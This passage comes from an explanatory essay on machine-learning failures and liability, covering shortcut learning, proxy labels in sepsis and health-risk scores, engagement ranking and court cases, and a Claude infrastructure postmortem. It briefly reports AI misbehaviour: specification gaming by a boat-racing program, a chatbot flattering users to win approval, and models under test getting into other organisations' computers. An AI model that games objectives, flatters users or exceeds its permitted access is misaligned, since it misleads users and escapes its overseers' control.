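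At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Most people would go by shape, but nothing in the pictures favours it, and all three rules would score the same on similar pictures. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. So the result depended on the engineers' choice of formula as well as their choice of pictures.

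Natural images also contain shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a dataset many times larger does not remove such shortcuts, because the added pictures of cows will also mostly show them on grass.

A shortcut is a rule the model has learned that relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. It does no harm while the two go together, but a shift in the inputs can separate them. An unfamiliar input, meaning one that differs from the training data, can therefore combine with a shortcut to cause a failure. The shortcut may also fail on inputs that were in the training data but too rare to have much effect on average performance.

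### Several models that pass the same test

Training data often do not determine which rule a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples that engineers set aside for testing). These models may behave very differently in use.

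One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknown numbers. At the start, each infected person infects *β* others a day and remains infectious for *D* days on average. Early case numbers then grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 a day both with *β* = 0.5 and *D* = 5 and with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 10. But at the epidemic's peak, about 23 per cent of the population is infected at once if *D* is 5, and about 40 per cent if *D* is 10. Someone who fits the model to the early cases may get either forecast, depending on the starting values.

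D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times, changing only the seed that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test pictures, the 50 models had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On average, a pair of models gave different answers for 16 per cent of ordinary pictures and 51 per cent of pictures that showed objects in unusual settings. A larger model trained on far more pictures did better on all these tests, but its retrained copies still varied.

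The same researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina. The copies differed more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but one was clearly more reliable than the other on the fifth.

The car's maker could therefore have released a classifier that misses the overturned caravan when most other runs of the same training would have produced one that makes the car brake for it. The test report would be accurate, but nobody could tell from it which of these classifiers is in the car. A maker could find out by training several models, which would take some computing time, and comparing them on a set of harder pictures.

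Retraining does not help when the shortcut improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which might have rested on information not in the picture, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. Any training run that scores well is therefore likely to use the marks, and the developers have to change the data.

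### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

The best-known shortcuts in medicine come from models built in 2018 and 2020. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

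Researchers trained one model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the joint test. A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95 per cent of the NIH X-rays, often from a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right.

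Identifying the hospital does not help when all the test cases come from one hospital. Tested this way, the joint model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as models trained on one hospital alone. Much of its 0.931 score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues also tested this directly by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on the joint test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the joint test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

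In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of model that other teams had recently published for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. Those teams had typically taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. The rebuilt models lost about half of their performance when tested at other hospitals. The researchers then swapped the left/right markers between a positive X-ray and a negative one, which multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

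The researchers also considered whether concept drift explained the drop. At the second source, a positive label meant a positive laboratory test, even if nothing was visible in the lungs. But the drop remained when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Later researchers developed ways to check the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that test a collection for one particular cue. Image sharpness and contrast gave away the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers developers a free tool that checks X-rays before training, and warns that more data do not necessarily help. Better data do not guarantee constant performance either. In *Impact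 of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, for which collection had continued eleven months longer.

### A sepsis warning in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

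Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Epic's fact sheet had given an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

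Unfamiliar patients do not explain the whole gap. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, a proxy label (a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters). The Michigan team also excluded warnings that came after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an order may predict sepsis well and still be useless for an early warning.

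In a later study of nine connected hospitals, the Epic sepsis model also performed worse at those with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in 2026, reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

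Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original formula, whose coefficients were the same everywhere, with an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital can train on its own records. The new version also uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers timed the warnings against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

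The improvement is substantial, but the study cannot show which change produced it. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so nobody knows how it would have performed without tuning. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system still had to warn at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have caught a different share. Depending on the health system, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

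### Tests after a failure

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colours poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. Engineers can investigate a classifier in the same way, by changing one cue and keeping everything else the same.

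If the car's classifier scores an upright caravan at 0.97 for "obstacle" and the score falls to 0.10 when engineers erase the shadow beneath it, the classifier depended on the shadow for that picture. If they paint a shadow under the overturned caravan and its score rises from 0.04 to 0.80, the missing shadow was probably part of the reason for the crash. But the edited picture is also unusual, and the classifier may be reacting to a smudge where the shadow was. The engineers should therefore erase strips of the same size elsewhere in the picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did with 1,000 random patches for each comparison. A result for one picture does not prove that the classifier relies on the same cue in others, and if the score does not change, the engineers have ruled out only the cue they tried.

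Testers can also score subgroups separately. If a classifier misses 30 per cent of overturned vehicles but only 2 per cent of vehicles overall, the scores show where the errors are but not why they occur. The classifier may have seen too few overturned vehicles in training, or it may rely on shadows. Testing it on upright vehicles on overcast days helps distinguish the two explanations, because these vehicles are familiar but cast hardly any shadow. If it misses many of them too, it probably relies on shadows. If it misses only overturned ones, a lack of examples is more likely.

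Subgroups are often small. If the 30 per cent comes from 12 misses in 40 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 18 to 45 per cent. Someone also has to think of checking the subgroup. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through images that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner, whose X-rays the archive stored with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart every time. A good score in a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut, because some cues work in many places. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

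The most direct way to check the maker's explanation is to compare the crash picture with the training data. If the data include 4,000 overturned caravans, the explanation is false. If they include none, the explanation is true but may be incomplete, because the classifier may still have relied on shadows. The comparison also depends on the measure of similarity. A white caravan on its side is close to a white van in average brightness, but its outline is not close to anything in the training data.

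A single picture cannot establish that the distribution has shifted. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of the test inputs were of the rare kind, so a failure on a rare input could have happened without a shift. To show a shift, investigators need many inputs collected during use. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) makes a similar point about medicine. With only one sample from the new setting, practitioners have to rely on anomaly detection, which measures how far the sample is from the training data, or on a model that outputs an uncertainty estimate.

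### When "outside the training data" is an excuse

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training data, which the maker chooses, as well as on road conditions. Whether unfamiliarity excuses the maker depends on whether the condition was foreseeable, whether it fell within the uses for which the maker offered the system, and whether the system could have detected it while running.

Foreseeability depends heavily on how the event is described. Hardly anyone would predict a white caravan on its side across two lanes at noon with its awning open, but almost anyone would predict that large objects sometimes block a motorway. A maker can fairly object that any crash looks predictable afterwards if it is described broadly enough. A maker who has searched accident reports and driven millions of test kilometres without meeting such an object also has a real defence. But a maker can prepare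 for the caravan without foreseeing it specifically. The useful description is the broadest one that engineers could have acted on, and the caravan was foreseeable at that level because they could have tested with large objects in unusual positions or added a sensor that measures distance without classifying anything.

The argument is easier to make for medical software, because a company that sells to hundreds of hospitals knows that their patients, scanners and habits differ, even if it can't list the differences. Hospitals share some of the responsibility, since they often install sepsis models without testing them locally, as Wong and colleagues note in the 2026 study. But a hospital can test a model only if the vendor gives it the means, and can retrain the model only if its design permits retraining.

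The stated domain limits what the maker has promised. If the manual permits motorway driving at any hour and the training pictures all show daylight, darkness was foreseeable and inside the domain. A maker who then says that darkness was outside the training data is admitting that it didn't train the system for conditions the manual allowed. If the manual excludes night driving, the maker has a better argument, unless the car still lets the driver switch the system on at night. It is harder to define a domain by objects than by roads or light, because no manual can list everything that might lie in a lane. A maker may say that "motorways by day" describes where the system works and never promised that it would recognise every object there, but drivers are unlikely to read it that way. The question came up when a Tesla hit a crossing truck, because the braking system's training images had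 not included crossing trucks as targets.

A system that recognises unusual inputs at run time can slow down, hand over or stay silent, even in conditions its maker never listed. In a simple version of this, Epic recommended withholding its second sepsis model's scores in the first hour when no blood count was available, because it had found them unreliable. As a result, between 9.8 and 30.1 per cent of encounters with sepsis across the four health systems were excluded from the study. These patients met the criteria before the model could give a usable score. For images, engineers can run several separately trained models and treat disagreement as a warning, since such models tend to disagree more on unusual inputs.

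But a maker whose car lacked such a detector was not necessarily at fault. Suppose the car judges ten pictures a second, and a detector flags 95 per cent of strange pictures and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In an hour of ordinary driving, it will flag about 360 of 36,000 pictures. If one picture in 100,000 is really strange, fewer than one flag in a thousand will be right. Engineers can make the car wait for several flags in a row before it reacts, but at motorway speed it travels more than 30 metres every second. A maker has a reason to leave the detector out if it tried one and found that it caused needless braking, but without trying one it would only be guessing.

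Shortcuts further weaken the excuse that the input was unfamiliar. If the classifier misses an upright lorry on an overcast day, and the training set contains overcast days, the input was not outside the training data. A run-time detector might not flag it, because the picture looks ordinary. The maker's best defence is then that the shortcut was hard to find, as with the reversed X-rays. That defence is weak for a shortcut based on shadows, because sorting existing test pictures by weather takes little effort. An injured driver who wants to make this argument needs the training pictures, the scores by subgroup and the recorded input from the crash, which the maker will usually hold.

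## Wrong training objectives and proxy labels as design defects

An injured driver who obtains the maker's training pictures may find that none were missing and that the classifier used no shortcut. The model may still have caused the harm because the engineers trained it towards the wrong goal. Such a model can score very well on its training objective, both in tests and in use, and still hurt people because that objective differs from what the engineers wanted. More data of the same kind won't help, since the model would only get better at the wrong task.

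### How an objective can miss its purpose

Engineers often train models on proxy labels, such as Epic's billing codes for sepsis, because they cannot measure the quantity they care about. A hospital wants to know which patients will need care, but its records show more clearly which patients cost money. The model learns to predict the proxy, so it makes errors where the proxy differs from that quantity.

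An objective can also use the right labels but weigh the errors wrongly. In the invented test of an obstacle classifier, lowering the threshold cut the misses from 20 to 8 but raised the needless brakings from 10 to 60. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a needless braking, the total harm is 20*k* + 10 at the higher threshold and 8*k* + 60 at the lower one, so the lower threshold is better if *k* is more than about 4.2. Engineers can build this weighting into training by multiplying the penalty for each missed obstacle by *k*. If they never discuss the weighting, they have in effect set *k* to 1, and few people would agree that hitting a caravan is only as bad as braking needlessly. Obstacles are much rarer on the road than in this test, so *k* would have to be higher there to justify the lower threshold.

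A system that acts on its surroundings may also find an unwanted way to score well. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A student who copies homework to get a good mark does the same. In a well-known case, designers rewarded a boat-racing program for scoring points, which people mostly collect on their way to the finish. The program scored roughly 20 per cent higher than human players but never finished a race, according to the web page *Specification Gaming*.

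A wrong label can mislead a model even when the model has no influence on the measurement, as when it predicts hospital bills from old records. A system that games its objective changes the measurement, and a more capable system will usually find more ways to do so. For example, a chatbot trained partly on users' approval can get it by flattering them, as OpenAI found in 2025.

### A health-risk score trained on cost

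Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019; reprinted in full in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) examined one of the most widely used scores. Outsiders can rarely see inside a commercial algorithm, but these researchers had its inputs, scores and training objective, along with data on the patients' later health.

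The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

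The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores.

The algorithm treated the two groups nearly alike when measured against its own objective, predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. The gap in illness arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the lower spending, including barriers that poor patients face even when they are insured, distrust of the health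 system and discrimination by doctors.

An example shows how a cost label produces this gap. Suppose health systems spend $1,000 per unit of need on group A but $700 on group B, which is 30 per cent less. The programme admits patients with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A patient in group A reaches the cut-off with 10 units of need, but a patient in group B needs 14.3 units (10,000 / 700), about 43 per cent more. In general, if spending on a group is lower by a fraction *d* at equal need, its members must have 1/(1 − *d*) times as much need to qualify. By this formula, the observed 26.3 per cent gap in illness corresponds to spending about 21 per cent less on equally ill patients.

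The model can do this without data on group membership, because each person's past bills already reflect the lower spending. More accurate cost predictions would not help either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected. An input such as distance from the nearest clinic could make a cost model more accurate but its selection worse, if patients who live far away cost less because they get less care.

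### What changed with the label

The paper's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients above the automatic cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on illness recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, which no developer could have known in advance.

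Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They tested each model on a held-out third of the data. The table shows what share of the total each model's top 3 per cent of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
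|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The rise from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is a better guide than the simulation to what a developer could have achieved by changing the label. The patients chosen by the health model accounted for a smaller share of costs, so a health system that wanted only to find expensive patients would prefer the cost model. But the algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, and the health model is better for finding sick patients.

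Doctors corrected little of the disparity, even though they had other information about the patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A manufacturer could not have relied on doctors to catch the problem.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, leaving the inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This was an experimental result, not a change in patients' care. When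 the paper appeared, they were still working on a version that the manufacturer could release. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic centre. The manufacturer's replication largely resolves this concern for that algorithm, but not for competing ones.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

A social media platform can show a user only a few of the posts it holds. In a typical ranking system, a model estimates how likely the user is to click on each post, comment on it or watch it to the end. A formula combines these estimates into a score, and the posts with the highest scores appear first. Users' actions provide new labels for the model every day, and engineers can check the estimates against them.

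Suppose a user is expected to watch one video for four minutes and another for six. Later, 80 per cent of viewers say the first was worth their time, but only 30 per cent say so of the second. A system that ranks by expected minutes puts the second video first. It uses minutes as a proxy for what users value and gives no weight to lost sleep. It may also learn to show whatever makes it hard to stop watching, which is close to specification gaming. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* lists content recommendation, autonomous vehicles and algorithmic trading as areas where such failures can be catastrophic.

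But minutes may be the right label for the company. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* points out that the features that keep people scrolling often also increase engagement, advertising space and return visits. The ranking system works by that commercial standard, so if it malfunctions, it does so by the standard of the user's interests. A court has to decide how far the company must respect those interests.

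Ranking is also only part of what keeps people on a platform. Infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to a page, and autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, do not require machine learning. A finding that such a feature is harmful provides little evidence about the objective on which the company trained its ranking model.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In the first social media addiction case to reach a verdict, a woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was 20 at the time of the trial, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists algorithmic recommendations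 among the features she blamed, along with infinite scroll, notifications and autoplay.

Her lawyers concentrated on design because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. In a November order, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) let the case go to a jury. Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to other people's content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl answered that a feature can itself create liability even if it works by driving a user to keep consuming harmful content. She cited K.G.M.'s testimony that infinite scroll had harmed her.

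Meta also asked Judge Kuhl to rule that the law barred claims about recommended content. She declined because California procedure does not let a judge decide part of a claim in this way. Her order therefore leaves open whether a company can be liable for training a ranking model on engagement.

In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users of the dangers. The jurors were not unanimous, according to the CBS News report *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube.

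K.G.M.'s claims were for negligence and negligent failure to warn, so the jury had to decide whether the companies had taken reasonable care. It did not have to decide whether Instagram was defective under strict product liability, which can make even a careful maker liable. The court also told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos. Autoplay starts the next video whatever it contains, but a ranking model affects users mainly by choosing the content. The verdict is therefore better evidence that juries may condemn features such as autoplay than that they will condemn a training objective.

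Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google said it would also appeal. Kuhl is a trial judge, and no appeals court has yet ruled on her reasoning.

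Settlements have since kept other juries in the Los Angeles litigation from reaching a verdict. A second trial began with jury selection in late October 2026, but Meta and then Snap settled with the two teenage plaintiffs. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* that the next test trials should begin in March. Thousands of cases are pending. In August, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion in total to nearly every American state and territory. It also promised changes for teenagers. Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial* says these include strict time limits and no notifications during school hours. The changes suggest that other designs were feasible, but a settlement does not establish that the old design was defective.

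The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case that state prosecutors brought over harm to children. A $25 billion penalty followed in New Mexico in October. It concerned misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), so it has little bearing on design.

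### Speech, causation and user choice

Meta argues that its choices about how to organise and present other people's posts are expression protected by the First Amendment. Kuhl replied that endless scroll is unlike a publisher's choice of what to put in a collection, because it affects how people use the platform whatever the posts contain. This seems right for autoplay and notifications. Ranking is harder, since a newspaper editor also decides what readers see first. The plaintiffs could answer that an editor judges the articles, whereas a model trained on minutes of use predicts only what a reader will do. But the company chose that objective and could call the choice an editorial policy too.

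The companies' strongest factual argument is probably about causation. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's data showed that she had watched its short videos, the part of the platform with infinite scroll, for an average of one minute a day. Under California law, however, she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and a harm can have several such factors.

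Before the trial, the evidence Kuhl cited was mostly K.G.M.'s own testimony and an expert's opinion that features of this kind can cause such harm. That is enough to send a dispute to a jury, but it does not isolate the effect of a feature on one person. Platforms can study this better because they can switch off autoplay for randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. But an experiment that measured only hours of use would not show whether the users' depression had improved.

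The companies also point to what users and parents could have done. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* mentions parental controls and screen-time tools. K.G.M. had testified that she used Instagram because she liked the content. Kuhl accepted that this might be relevant, but distinguished her reason for starting from the features that kept her using it. An engagement label doesn't capture this distinction, because an hour that a user enjoyed and an hour when she was trying to stop produce the same number.

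The argument from choice is weaker for a nine-year-old than for an adult. It also depends on what users knew. The companies said neither K.G.M. nor her mother had read the terms of service. K.G.M.'s expert replied that warnings should be large and prominent. Her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers.

Snap's defence was that its app differs from the others because it "opens to a camera, not a feed". The settlement meant that no jury tested this, but the argument illustrates why findings about one platform may not apply to another with a different design.

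### Whether a risk score is a product

A badly chosen objective cannot be a product defect if the model is not legally a product. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates the risk that a defendant will flee or endanger the community. New Jersey judges use it when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the formula after her son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a court had released days earlier.

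The appeals court ruled against Rodgers because the formula was not a product under the Restatement, which defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, or something sufficiently analogous. The foundation had not distributed the formula commercially, which Rodgers did not contest on appeal. The formula was also neither tangible nor analogous to something tangible, since information, guidance and recommendations are not products under the Restatement. The judges added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

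Rodgers had argued that the formula's defects made it unfit for its purpose. The court answered that New Jersey's law covers defective products, "not … anything that causes harm or fails to achieve its purpose". It therefore did not examine whether the formula was badly designed, and it did not address causation either. The trial judge had held that the assessment "merely informs a judge's decision", as quoted in Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019).

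The decision is not binding precedent, and it interprets the law of only one state. Unlike the formula, the hospital risk score was sold commercially by its manufacturer, and the hospital used it to select some patients automatically, so the argument that it merely informed somebody would be weaker. But the score is still a number used to recommend a decision, and a court that followed *Rodgers* closely could dismiss a product claim about it.

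Later courts have let claims about software go further. Kuhl's rulings let a jury hold companies liable for software design under ordinary negligence, which does not require a product in the Restatement's sense. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot maker to proceed. These decisions make it less likely that developers can always avoid scrutiny by pointing out that software is intangible, but they do not overrule *Rodgers*, because they come from other courts and apply other states' laws.

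### Choosing a label as a design decision

Labelling can go wrong in production as well as in design. If a maker tells its staff to label overturned vehicles as obstacles and they mark 500 of them as background, the data depart from the maker's plan. Under New Jersey's statute, which the US District Court for the District of New Jersey quotes in *Rodgers*, a product is defective if it "deviated from the design specifications, formulae, or performance standards of the manufacturer". A model trained on those 500 mistakes might fit that description, but the cost model does not, because every label was the cost that its manufacturer meant to record. Any complaint about the cost label must therefore concern the manufacturer's plan. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* also places this kind of error at the stage of "model definition and design".

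A design decision is not necessarily a defect. The manufacturer of the health score had respectable reasons for choosing to predict costs. The programmes exist partly to save money, cost data are easy to obtain, and other developers did the same. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs. An investigator has to weigh these reasons against the alternatives the manufacturer had and the checks it could have made.

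Alternatives were available, since the researchers could predict chronic conditions from the same kind of data without new inputs or training methods. The danger was also foreseeable. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spends less on Black patients with equal needs. A developer who knew this and trained on spending had a reason to compare scores with illness in each group. The comparison would not necessarily have needed much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a newer method on the health-cost case and detected the distorted label with 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available. That method did not exist when the manufacturer built its score, but comparing illness at equal scores requires only averages.

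The manufacturer confirmed the result quickly, so it could probably have made the comparison earlier, but there is no sign that it did. Hospitals that bought the score also had the medical records needed to check it, though they may not have known what the label was. A manufacturer that calls its output a "health risk score" without explaining that it predicts bills makes such a check less likely.

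The choice of label is harder to criticise in sepsis care, because doctors disagree about when sepsis begins and every available definition is imperfect. A developer that compared several definitions, explained which one it used and tested the model against treatment decisions would have a good defence even if its chosen definition later proved inferior.

For a platform, much of this evidence is in the company's files. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube knew their platforms could harm minors, but that finding concerned the platforms as a whole. To show that ranking by engagement was a defective design, a plaintiff would need to know which quantities the company trained its model to predict and how it combined them. Internal experiments would be particularly useful. If a company had tested a ranking that also counted whether users later regretted the time they spent, found that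 it reduced compulsive use with little harm to the business, and kept the old formula, the plaintiff would have evidence of a known harm and a feasible alternative.

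## Bugs and trained behaviour in language-model incident reports

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal experiments, but makers of language models sometimes publish their own accounts of failures. In 2025 Anthropic traced a run of bad answers to bugs in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models, which is a malfunction in the narrow sense. The same year, OpenAI traced a chatbot's flattery to how it had rewarded the model in training. In 2026, models under test got into other organisations' computers. Both kinds of cause were present, and the blame is divided differently in the reports on those incidents.

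### Three bugs that degraded Claude's answers

In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. A few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but on 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they distributed requests among servers, and the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to give high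 probabilities to tokens (words or pieces of words) that rarely belonged in the context, which produced the Thai characters.

The remaining bug was in a compiler. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one at random from the most likely. On one type of chip, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified example, one step sets a cut-off at the most likely token's probability, 0.4110. Another step stores that probability less precisely, as 0.4102, and discards the token for falling below the cut-off. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse bug in which a fast, approximate method of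 finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The engineers isolated this bug with a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic states the standard it missed, which is that users should get answers of the same quality whichever hardware serves them. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If it had, the same bad answers would have resulted from a business decision rather than a malfunction.

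Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were noisy. Suppose a model normally scores 80 per cent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the router misdirects 0.8 per cent of them and half of those answers become wrong, the score drops by 0.4 points, but chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

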